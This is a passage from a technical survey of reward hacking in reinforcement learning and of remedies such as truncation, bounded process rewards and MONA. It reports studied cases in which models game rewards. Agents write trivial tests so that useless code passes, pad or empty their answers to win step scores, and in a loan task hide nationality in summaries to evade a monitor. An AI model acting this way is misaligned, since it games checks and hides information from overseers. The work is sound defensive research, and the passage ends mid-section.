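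Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, instead stop a rollout when several networks' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold, or after 10 steps. The threshold adjusts during training, but the developer must choose a factor that scales it. On a simulated humanoid, a factor that was too high let the agent exploit the simulator's errors. One that was too low also destabilised learning, probably because the remaining data were so narrow that the critic overfitted. With a suitable factor, the method learned faster than MBPO on most of the simulated robots. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) applies adaptive lookahead to language-model agents, which consider imagined future steps before they act.

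Both the 2019 and 2024 methods assume that the agent knows the reward function, so their stopping rules respond only to errors in the dynamics. A developer could apply the same idea to the reward by training several reward models and ending the rollout when they disagree. This would only catch errors that the models don't share. For example, all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised honest hedging, so they might agree closely on a wrong score. The rollout would also have to end without bootstrapping, or the critic's value estimate could reintroduce the doubtful reward.

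### How planning length affects a learned world model

*HaM-World* (2026) tests different planning lengths with a world model, or learned simulator. Before each action, the agent imagines 128 action sequences, keeps the 16 with the highest predicted return, and generates new sequences around them, for six rounds. It takes the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again from the new state. The researchers trained agents to plan 6 steps ahead on four simulated control tasks, then changed only the planning length.

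| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best length and its return | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps | Prediction error at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 steps, 63.6 | 61.7 | +4.8% | 7.3 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 steps, 196.2 | 168.1 | −8.8% | 9.5 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 steps, 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% | 11.6 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 steps, 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% | 14.1 |

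The best rollout lengths ranged from 6 to 14 steps. Performance on three of the four tasks was worse at 20 steps than at 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. Accumulated prediction error probably explains part of the decline, since the only task that improved had the smallest error. But it doesn't explain the size of the declines, because performance fell far less on Reacher than on Finger even though Reacher had the larger error. The results may also favour lengths near 6 because the agents used that length while collecting their training data.

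This planner also bootstraps, adding a learned value estimate with a weight of γ^H at the end of each imagined sequence. At the γ of 0.99 used in training, that weight is 94% after 6 steps and 82% after 20. An agent planning 6 steps ahead therefore still has an optimization horizon of about 100 steps. The paper measures return and prediction error against the environment's reward, which is assumed to be correct, so it offers no evidence about exploitation of a flawed reward.

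### Agents trained on simulated rollouts

Language-model agents now also train in learned simulators. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use websites, without visiting any during training. A larger language model predicted how each page would change after a click or typed text. Rollouts started from states in recorded browsing sessions and lasted at most five steps. Expert recordings replaced half of the rollouts. The agent completed 31.0% of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, compared with 26.7% for the best earlier method tested.

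Rollouts of four or five steps worked best. Shorter ones often ended before the agent could finish a task, while longer ones accumulated invented page content. The simulator's error rates make this plausible. About 36% of actions in the evaluation data led to a new page, and the simulator got roughly 12% of those pages completely wrong, so about 4% of all steps produced a completely wrong page. If errors are independent, a five-step rollout has an 80% chance of avoiding such a page, compared with 41% for a twenty-step rollout.

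Unlike MBPO, *DynaWeb* uses hard truncation. It has no critic, and its only reward comes at the end of the rollout, when a language model judges whether the agent completed the task. The cutoff rules out plans that earn reward only after the fifth step, but the agent could still learn, within five steps, to make the simulator invent a confirmation page, which the judge would then accept. Ding and colleagues report success rates on the benchmarks, but not how often the judge was wrong during training.

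*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how short rollouts can teach a long task when there is a critic. The researchers improved a robot-control model inside a learned simulator, with a reward from a detector trained to recognise successful final states. Rollouts from early in a task were often too short to reach success, so they started most rollouts near the end at first, then gradually moved the starting points earlier. Once the critic has learned that late states are valuable, a rollout that starts earlier only has to reach one of them. The robot succeeded on 71.2% of long tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 64.4% for an earlier method. If the detector mistakenly rewarded the final state of a long exploit, a critic could pass credit for the exploit backwards in the same way.

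Tang and colleagues took reward exploitation into account. They trained a second network to estimate how much of a task the robot had completed, which could have supplied a reward at every step. But the network had learned from expert demonstrations and would be unreliable in the states that a less skilled robot reaches, so rewarding the robot for a higher estimate could have led it to raise the estimate without making progress. They therefore used the network only to choose starting points, for which it just has to distinguish early stages from late ones.

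Neither system's success rate shows whether shorter rollouts reduce exploitation. A developer could measure this by training at several rollout lengths, replaying a sample of the rewarded rollouts in the real environment, and counting how many succeed there. Some failures would come from errors in the simulator's dynamics and others from errors in the judge or detector. Scoring the real final states with the same judge or detector would separate the two, since a high score for a real failure is a reward error.

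## Choosing the unit of optimisation in language-model training

Discounting and truncation both operate on steps, so their effect depends on what the developer counts as a step. For a language model, a step can be a token, a line of reasoning, a turn, a whole response or a whole episode. A smaller unit shortens the optimization horizon only if rewards earned outside the unit don't influence the actions inside it. Many methods that use smaller units still let outside rewards influence those actions.

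### Which rewards reach which actions

A reasoning step is a short piece of working, such as one line of a calculation. A turn is one output of the model, up to when a tool or a user replies. A response is everything the model produces for one request, which may span many turns if the model uses tools. An episode is the whole task or conversation. When a model answers a single question without tools, the turn, the response and the episode are the same.

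The table assumes myopic training at each level, so that each unit gets credit for its own reward and nothing later.

| Unit | Reward that influences its tokens | A multi-step exploit that loses its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A score for that token | Any exploit longer than one token |
| Reasoning step | A score for that step | Padding a solution with extra steps to collect more scores |
| Turn | A score for that output | Writing easy tests in one turn so that a useless program passes in the next |
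| Whole response | A score for everything written for one request | Steering a conversation towards requests that are easy to score well on |
| Whole episode | All rewards until the task or conversation ends | Changing users' habits so that later conversations score better |

Honest work that spans several units loses its delayed reward too.

Most agent training treats the whole task as the unit of optimisation. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a set-up in which the agent receives one reward when the task ends and a reward of zero for every earlier token. Everything the agent does, from the first tool call on, gets its credit from that final reward.

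Methods with "turn" in their name often do not shorten the horizon. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit, describes *Turn-PPO* (2025) as treating each response and the feedback it receives as one large action. This changes how the algorithm divides up the task, but a PPO return still includes later turns unless the discount factor γ is 0. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also calculates a turn's return as the discounted sum of its own reward and those of later turns.

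*ToolVerse* (2026) splits the credit for a turn into a local part, which depends on whether the turn's tool calls are correct, and a future part, which is the discounted sum of later rewards. The future part counts only if the current turn is valid. This rule blocks plans that begin with a faulty call, but not exploits made up of valid calls. Dropping the future part would make the method myopic. That could lose much of the benefit of multi-turn reinforcement learning, since *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains mainly to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, not to better single actions.

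The unit of optimisation matters little when the exploit fits inside one reply. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model to talk with patients, first by scoring one reply at a time and then over simulated conversations of up to four replies, where every reply received the same credit. The model exploited the reward model in both cases, and some of the exploits were the same, such as asking several questions at once or presenting questions as a list of options.

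### Why treating a response as one action doesn't change the objective

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of dividing a response into actions. PPO usually treats each token as an action and assigns the reward model's score to the last one. The other approach treats the whole response as one action. When the discount factor γ is 1, both maximise the expected score of the response.

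The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y) = log π(y₁) + log π(y₂) + … + log π(y_T)

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, adjusts the model to raise the log probability of a response in proportion to the response's score. This log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the preceding text. Treating the whole response as one action therefore produces the same update as treating each token as an action and giving every token the full score as its reward.

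*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of two responses with scores of 3 and 1. The average is 2, so every token of the first response gets a credit of +1 and every token of the second gets −1. If token 5 prepares an exploit that succeeds at token 900, token 5 gets full credit whether the unit of optimisation is the token or the whole response. The book explains that almost everyone sets γ = 1, which means no discounting, because the score applies to the response as a whole and there is no principled reason to give early tokens less credit. It adds that discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose tool calls are separate decisions.

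The two updates are identical only while the model being updated is the one that wrote the responses. In practice it has usually changed a little since then. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that the token version is then a first-order approximation of the response version. The response version weights R by how much more likely the response has become, which is a product of one ratio per token. The token version in effect adds the tokens' changes instead of multiplying their ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.01% more likely, the exact weight is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.100. If each has become 0.1% more likely, the exact weight is 2.72 and the approximation is 2.00.

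This gap can make training unstable. Zheng and colleagues reduce it by limiting how outdated the responses are and by limiting numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives an equal gradient when the two models coincide. The approximation error does not affect how far ahead rewards count.

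Other implementation details change the weight of a response without changing its horizon. In the book's example, averaging the loss over the tokens of each response gives a gradient of 0.25 per token for a 4-token response and 0.14 for a 7-token response. Summing the loss instead removes this difference.

The choice of algorithm can still affect results. Across several models and two datasets, Ahmadian and colleagues found that vanilla policy gradient, a simpler algorithm that credits each token with the full return that follows it, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They attribute this to PPO's critic, which estimates later rewards and introduces errors that aren't worth accepting when the model already writes well. Both algorithms optimised the same reward, so the better one would presumably also be better at finding exploits in it.

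A token-level method would shorten the planning horizon only if it trained each token solely on that token's own reward. If the score is given only at the end of the text, it would then train only the end-of-text token, and the model would learn when to stop but not what to write. Optimising smaller units therefore requires a separate reward for each unit.

### Process reward models

An outcome reward model judges whether a solution reaches the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step, given the question and the steps so far. Developers can pay people to mark the steps, as in PRM800K, a large public dataset of annotated mathematics solutions. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) marked steps more cheaply by having another model complete the solution eight times from each step. A step counted as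 correct if any completion reached the right answer.

Labels of this kind forecast the final answer, much as a critic's estimate forecasts later reward. If the answer checker has a flaw, a step that prepares to exploit it can get a good label, and training each step only on its own score would still reward the plan. Human labels avoid this if the annotators judge whether a step is correct rather than where it leads.

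The completion method also gives good labels to some bad steps. If a model recovers from a certain mistake 20% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight completions will succeed, in which case the mistake counts as correct. A pointless step usually gets a good label too, because it doesn't prevent the completions from succeeding.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on MATH, a set of competition problems. The untrained model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Training on a reward for correct answers raised this to 30.6%. When they added step scores from a process reward model (PRM) to that reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The model had learned to write many short, useless steps, eventually consisting of single words or emoji. One such solution had a return of 146, while a correct answer was worth 5.

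### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace this kind of hacking to the standard return, which credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. This sum can grow with the number of steps. Their method, PURE, gives the lowest step score in the solution to that step and every step before it, and gives zero to the steps after it. They adapted the idea from how developers use PRMs to choose among finished answers, commonly rating each solution by its weakest step.

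Suppose a four-step solution consists of a plan, an equation, a wrong calculation and an answer based on it. The PRM gives these steps 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.2. With γ = 1, the credit is as follows.

| Step | Own score (γ = 0) | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Equation | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum strongly encourages the plan and discourages the attempt to calculate, so a model trained on this signal learns to plan without solving anything. The minimum discourages everything up to and including the mistake, much as a reward for correct final answers would.

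PURE approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores before adding them up. Each score r gets a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), where T is a temperature that Cheng and colleagues set to 0.1. In the example, the wrong calculation gets 98% of the weight, and the first three steps each get a return of −0.59 instead of exactly −0.6. The rest of the training code stays the same.

Padding a solution with extra steps can raise the sum of its step scores but not the minimum. A correct solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 has a sum of 3.3 and a minimum of 0.7. Adding five planning steps scored 0.8 each raises the sum to 7.3 and leaves the minimum at 0.7. But a response made up only of planning steps scored 0.8 has a minimum of 0.8, higher than that of the correct solution. Using the minimum therefore removes the reward for adding steps, but still rewards choosing steps that the process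 reward model (PRM) overrates.

PURE's success is not evidence for a short horizon, because the minimum covers as many future steps as the sum does. The plan in the table gets −0.6 because of a mistake two steps later. A myopic rule would credit each step with only its own score (the "own score" column). That rule gives no extra credit for a longer response, but it still favours another plan worth 0.8 over a calculation that risks −0.6.

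#### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, then trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared PRM scores alone, final-answer checks alone, and PRM scores combined with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems. Both PRM columns use the minimum rule.

| Model | Untrained | PRM only | Answer check only | PRM and some answer checks |
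|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With the sum rule, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without answer checks. By step 80 the average score was about 30, well below the untrained model's. With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy on one test set in about 30% of the steps needed with answer checks alone.

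The combined method's large lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends on a single test, AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. Without that test, all three average between 45% and 46%. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect what happened later. With the PRM alone, the minimum rule only delayed hacking. Around step 270, the PRM's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. This happened in every PRM-only experiment.

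#### Three ways the models exploited the PRM

Under the sum rule, models learned to write out reasoning without solving the problem. When asked to compute a trigonometric expression, one model wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply but never substituted any numbers.

Another hack made the whole response a single step. PURE separates steps at double line breaks, and one version of the training subtracted an average score in a way that penalised responses with more steps. The model stopped writing double line breaks. In one example, it solved a geometry problem in one unbroken block and gave the wrong length for the median of a triangle. The same problem could affect any method that relies on small units if the model controls where they begin and end. Tool calls and user messages are harder for a model to avoid than line breaks.

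The most common hack in PRM-only training was to write almost nothing. Models answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or returned an empty response. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it did not penalise these responses for stopping there. The minimum rule probably contributed, since a response with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept this hack from taking hold.

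Answer checks could also fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward model's scores, the language model began producing long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer. The checker accepted these responses, and training collapsed within five updates.

Averaging the step scores doesn't solve the problem either. *ScalePRM* (2025) gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the solution, and the number of steps still rose throughout training. A model can raise the average by adding easy steps, although the average can't grow without limit. Another method with no penalty on steps collapsed to single-step solutions.

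### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues had already proposed two ways to bound the sum of step rewards. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so extra steps can never add reward. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer.

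Applied to the four-step solution, with a threshold of 0 for Clip, the two rules give these results.

| Step | PRM score | Reward, Clip | Return, Clip | Reward, Delta | Return, Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Equation | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Under Delta, the differences cancel when summed, so the return for each step before the last equals that step's own PRM score. This is equivalent to training each of these steps with γ = 0 on the PRM, while the reward for a correct answer still reaches every step. Delta is the only rule in this group that shortens a horizon, and it does so only for the PRM reward, which is the easiest to exploit. The cancellation requires γ = 1 in the training code, so a developer who also lowers γ would partly undo it.

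Delta does bound the reward, as claimed. PRM scores in this work go no higher than 1, so the step scores can add at most 1 point to a solution, while a correct answer adds 5. Padding can no longer outweigh correctness, as it did in the solution with a return of 146. A step that looks better than it is can still get extra reward, but only a fraction of a point. Clip caps the step scores at zero, which leaves a small incentive to write fewer steps because each step can only lose points.

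| Reward used in training | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| With unbounded step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

These results are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model when it always picks its most likely token. Both rules prevented the collapse, but the best combination beat the plain answer reward by less than one point. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, further training with both rules raised accuracy only from 83.3% to 83.4%. The experiment gives developers good reason to bound step scores if they have chosen to use them, but little reason to use them when a reliable answer check exists. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists both rules among the defences against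 repetition.

Gao and colleagues also tested the rules on solutions they had padded by hand. A fixed penalty per step still gave some padded solutions a higher return than the original, because the PRM's score for a useless step exceeded the penalty. Clip and Delta kept the return bounded, and with Clip the return fell as repetition increased.

### Scoring each turn by itself

If summation were the whole problem, crediting each turn only with its own process score would solve it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) reports a relevant experiment, although its purpose was to compare ways of assigning credit. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to edit film trailers with media tools. The tasks were selecting shots, ordering them, making a rough cut and making a fine cut with sound and transitions. Training used 716 tasks from 43 films,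 and testing used 81 tasks from six others.

One reward scored the finished edit. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn from the history so far and the tool's reply. The credit for a turn was

outcome credit + λ · process credit

Here λ is the weight on the process score and is unrelated to PPO's λ. The outcome credit was the same for every turn in a run. The process credit compared a turn's score with those of other attempts at the same task, at the same turn number. It didn't include the scores of later turns, so the process reward had a horizon of one turn.

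With λ fixed at 0.5, the agent still exploited the process reward, which continued to rise after update 30 of 50 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept inspecting footage and calling tools, and often ran out of budget before submitting anything.

| Measure | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed process weight | Decayed process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
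| Selecting shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Fine cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per run | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Runs stopped by the budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the score for selecting shots fell to about what an agent would get by submitting every shot it was given (0.478). One more look at the footage seems sensible to a judge who considers a single turn, so taking another look is a single-step exploit that the agent can repeat. The horizon of the process reward cannot be shortened further, and the reward with the longer horizon measured the task better.

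Zhao, Cao and Hu solved most of the problem by reducing λ to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent kept the useful habit of checking its footage, and later training rewarded only the result. The researchers chose this window after watching the fixed-weight run go wrong, so a developer with a new task would have to watch for the same divergence and set the schedule accordingly.

The process scores helped most on the fine cut, which took the untrained agent 87 turns on average. Good and bad turns were far more mixed there than in the other tasks, and an outcome reward gives every turn the same credit. On the three shorter tasks, the outcome reward alone did about as well as the decayed version.

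*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports a similar failure in web agents. When each step earned its own reward, agents kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form. But when steps earned reward only if the whole task succeeded, a new agent that always failed got no signal. The guide recommends always keeping safety and formatting rewards on, checking progress from the website's state instead of the agent's actions, and making efficiency bonuses depend on success.

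The same guide favours optimising single tokens by training a model to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. If the teacher is good, this leaves no learned scorer to exploit. Zhao, Cao and Hu tested a variant of this method on their editing tasks, using a copy of the untrained model with extra information as the teacher. Neither version they tried improved the agent. It scored 0.277, about the same as without training, when the teacher saw the reference answers, and 0.044 when the teacher saw suggestions for each turn.

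### The end of the episode as a horizon

Every method so far ignores rewards from later episodes. If a chat assistant encourages a user to depend on it, and the user gives higher ratings next week, those ratings don't count towards the return for today's conversation. Training within episodes therefore gives the model no direct incentive to influence later ones, though it may still do so by accident.

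Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that this protection can fail when another process selects among the models that training produces. They call an incentive hidden when it exists in the environment but the learner doesn't learn to act on it, and revealed when the learner does.

Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The reward in each round depends on both moves.

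| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and reduces the next round's reward by 1. An agent with γ above 0.5 should therefore cooperate, and an agent with γ = 0 should defect. At γ = 0, each round is effectively its own episode, so cooperation is a sign that the agent has responded to rewards beyond its horizon. Cooperation here stands for any action that sacrifices present reward to change future conditions, so it is not necessarily desirable.

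Agents trained with REINFORCE at γ = 0 defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents then cooperated, even though each still trained with γ = 0. Agents that happened to cooperate had created better conditions for themselves, so they scored higher at selection and were copied. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more likely.

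Selection produced cooperation even when it was applied after every round. An agent that usually cooperates probably did so in the previous round, so it tends to score better in the current one. Cooperation also appeared when a second REINFORCE loop, which maximised reward summed over several rounds, replaced the selection step.

Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs at γ = 0. Because the agent tends to repeat its last action, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its estimates of immediate reward can then be about equal for the two actions. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but a small test like this can check whether a particular algorithm behaves myopically.

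Moving agents between copies of the environment after each round reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most settings, because an agent no longer benefited from conditions it had created. But with ten agents and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In a more realistic simulation, a system recommended news articles, and its choices changed both what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the system's predictions more accurate, but it also shifted users' interests further and changed the user base faster. Compared with equally accurate systems trained without it, systems with this training showed the extra shift only if they predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so tests of weaker systems would have missed it. The remedy of moving systems between user groups didn't prevent the shift.

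Krueger and colleagues worked with very small models, and population-based training selects among models far more often than most language-model developers do. But developers also choose between checkpoints, sometimes using data from people who have already spent weeks with a candidate model. Picking the checkpoint with the best ratings or the most returning users favours whatever behaviour earned those ratings or brought users back, even if training within episodes did not reward it. A developer who relies on the episode boundary can reduce this pressure by comparing candidates on new users and counting only each user's first conversation.

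## Replacing lost foresight with an overseer's approval

A shorter horizon removes the reward for slow honest work as well as for slow exploits. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is meant to restore the reward for honest work. An overseer judges how useful each action will be later, without seeing its results, and training adds this judgement to the action's immediate reward. The agent then gains from starting a long plan only if the overseer can see why the first steps are worthwhile. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method at Google DeepMind, drawing on a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano for agents that act on an overseer's approval.

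### Ordinary, myopic and MONA objectives

The three kinds of training differ in the quantity that each action should maximise:

ordinary: Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

myopic: Rₜ₊₁

MONA: Rₜ₊₁ + Aₜ

Here Aₜ is the approval reward for the action at step t. It can come from a person, a reward model fitted to people's judgements, or another AI model, but it must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

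In an earlier example, routine work earned 1 point per step, a legitimate project earned 12 points at time 5, and an exploit earned 50 points at time 10, when the episode ended. Suppose the overseer bases its approval of each first step on how much honest reward it estimates can still follow. The first step of the exploit looks pointless but leaves time for ten steps of routine work, so the overseer gives it an approval of 10.

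| First action | Immediate reward | Approval | Ordinary (γ = 1) | Myopic | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| First step of the project | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| First step of the exploit | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary training favours the exploit, myopic training favours routine work, and MONA favours the project. The overseer can fail to recognise the exploit as long as they see no benefit in its first step. The developer doesn't need to know how many steps the exploit takes, as they would to choose a cut-off for truncation. The approval can also be somewhat wrong. If the other estimates are accurate, the project stays ahead of routine work unless the overseer undervalues it by more than 6 points, and ahead of the exploit unless the overseer overvalues the exploit's first step by more than 7.

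Approval serves the same purpose as the critic's estimate in bootstrapping. A critic learns to value the early steps of an exploit from the proxy rewards that the agent collects, but an overseer who never sees those rewards doesn't learn this from them.

#### Looking M steps ahead

The cut-off doesn't have to come after one step. Farquhar and colleagues also describe M-step myopia, which counts the environment's rewards for M steps and leaves the rest to the overseer:

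Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(M−1) · R(t+M) + approval of the situation after M steps

This is essentially MONA when M = 1 and ordinary reinforcement learning when M is as long as the episode. At M = 6, the reward for the project in the example falls inside the window, so the agent can learn the project without the overseer's help, but the reward for the exploit still falls outside the window.

Incentives are harder to analyse when M is greater than 1, because rewards inside the window change how the agent behaves at later steps, which changes the return of the current action. As with hard truncation, an agent can also complete the early part of a long exploit by chance and then find the remaining steps inside its window. Farquhar and colleagues expect these effects to be milder than those of full-horizon optimisation, but they can't rule out exploits longer than M steps.

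A larger M doesn't guarantee more reward either. The paper describes a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. This would happen if one path gave rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gave −1, 10 and −100.

### What the incentive theorem covers

The main theoretical result concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more of what training maximises by controlling that quantity directly. Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The agent has a control incentive over a quantity whenever a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts for the action.

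Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward. MONA trains the agent only on the immediate reward and the approval, so the paths stop at the situation the action directly produces. The agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a later reward, even if it could do so without any monitor noticing.

The agent still gains by raising the approval itself, for instance by making a harmful action look useful to a human rater. MONA does not prevent this kind of single-step exploit. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a trained model may still behave in ways that training never rewarded.

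Suppose the overseer's approval of an action equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after it. A perfectly trained MONA agent then earns at least as much as the expert from every state, and it is optimal if the expert is. This is because the agent can always copy the expert's next action and departs from it only when another action is worth more.

Both results measure success by the environment's own reward. If that reward is flawed, the expert who earns the most of it is one who exploits it, and approval based on that expert would teach the agent to do the same. The approval has to come from someone pursuing the intended goal.

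### Experiments with two turns

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on two tasks, using the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each task had two turns with a reward after each, and both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first turn with the second turn's reward. The first turn's own reward served as the approval, because it was given for work meant to be used in the next turn.

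#### Writing tests and then a program

In the coding task described earlier, an agent can write easy tests so that a useless program passes them. The researchers used 649 short Python problems for training and another 500 for evaluation. In the first turn, the agent wrote ten tests, and a frozen model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second turn, the agent wrote a program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 points per character. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

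The exploit developed gradually under ordinary training. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word, it tested only single words and an empty input, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent often repeated one test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned the same value.

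The length penalty probably strengthened the exploit. Removing 50 characters from a program raised the reward as much as passing one more of the ten tests, and very short programs can pass trivial tests.

Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more training reward than the MONA agent but did worse on thorough tests that it hadn't written. The MONA agent also tried writing easy tests during training, but its first turn got no credit for reward earned in the second, so training didn't reinforce the exploit.

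The MONA agent's broader tests can't have come from the approval reward, which didn't depend on coverage. They presumably reflect how the original model wrote tests, which MONA training gave it little reason to change. A model that wrote narrow tests from the start might keep writing them, and might even get slightly more approval for them, because simple tests are easier to get right.

#### Deciding on loans

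In the loan task, the agent first summarised an invented application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers didn't want the applicant's nationality to affect the decision, but they built the data so that using it would increase the reward. The decision rewarded as correct always matched nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that relied on cash flow alone would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. A frozen model monitored the summaries and subtracted up to 1 point for references to nationality.

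The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, which should be impossible without using nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The monitor hardly ever flagged either agent, and average penalties were below 0.002.

To find out whether nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same decision as the correct one. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, so its summaries must have covertly conveyed nationality. The MONA agent's reward barely changed. All five runs of each method showed this pattern.

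The agent hid the information even without pressure from the monitor. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of the visible text and passed it on covertly. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Removing a penalty for visible misconduct may therefore not be enough to keep an agent's reasoning visible.

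### The camera gridworld

In the camera gridworld, the researchers could vary the horizon over many steps. On a 4×4 board, the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. The designers want it to deliver one box. A second box adds 1 point, while the penalty for all 50 steps is only 0.5, so the agent scores higher by blocking the camera and delivering both boxes, despite the extra steps.

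The approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. It reflected how much reward that policy would earn from the agent's next position. The researchers added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes, and varied how many steps ahead the agent planned.

With accurate approval, an agent that planned one step ahead delivered one box and stopped. The exploit became more common at longer horizons. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with heavy noise, there was a horizon that gave good performance without the exploit. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided the exploit better than an agent with very noisy approval, perhaps because noise can make the steps towards an exploit look valuable by chance.

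The researchers also trained neural networks with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from the data they released:

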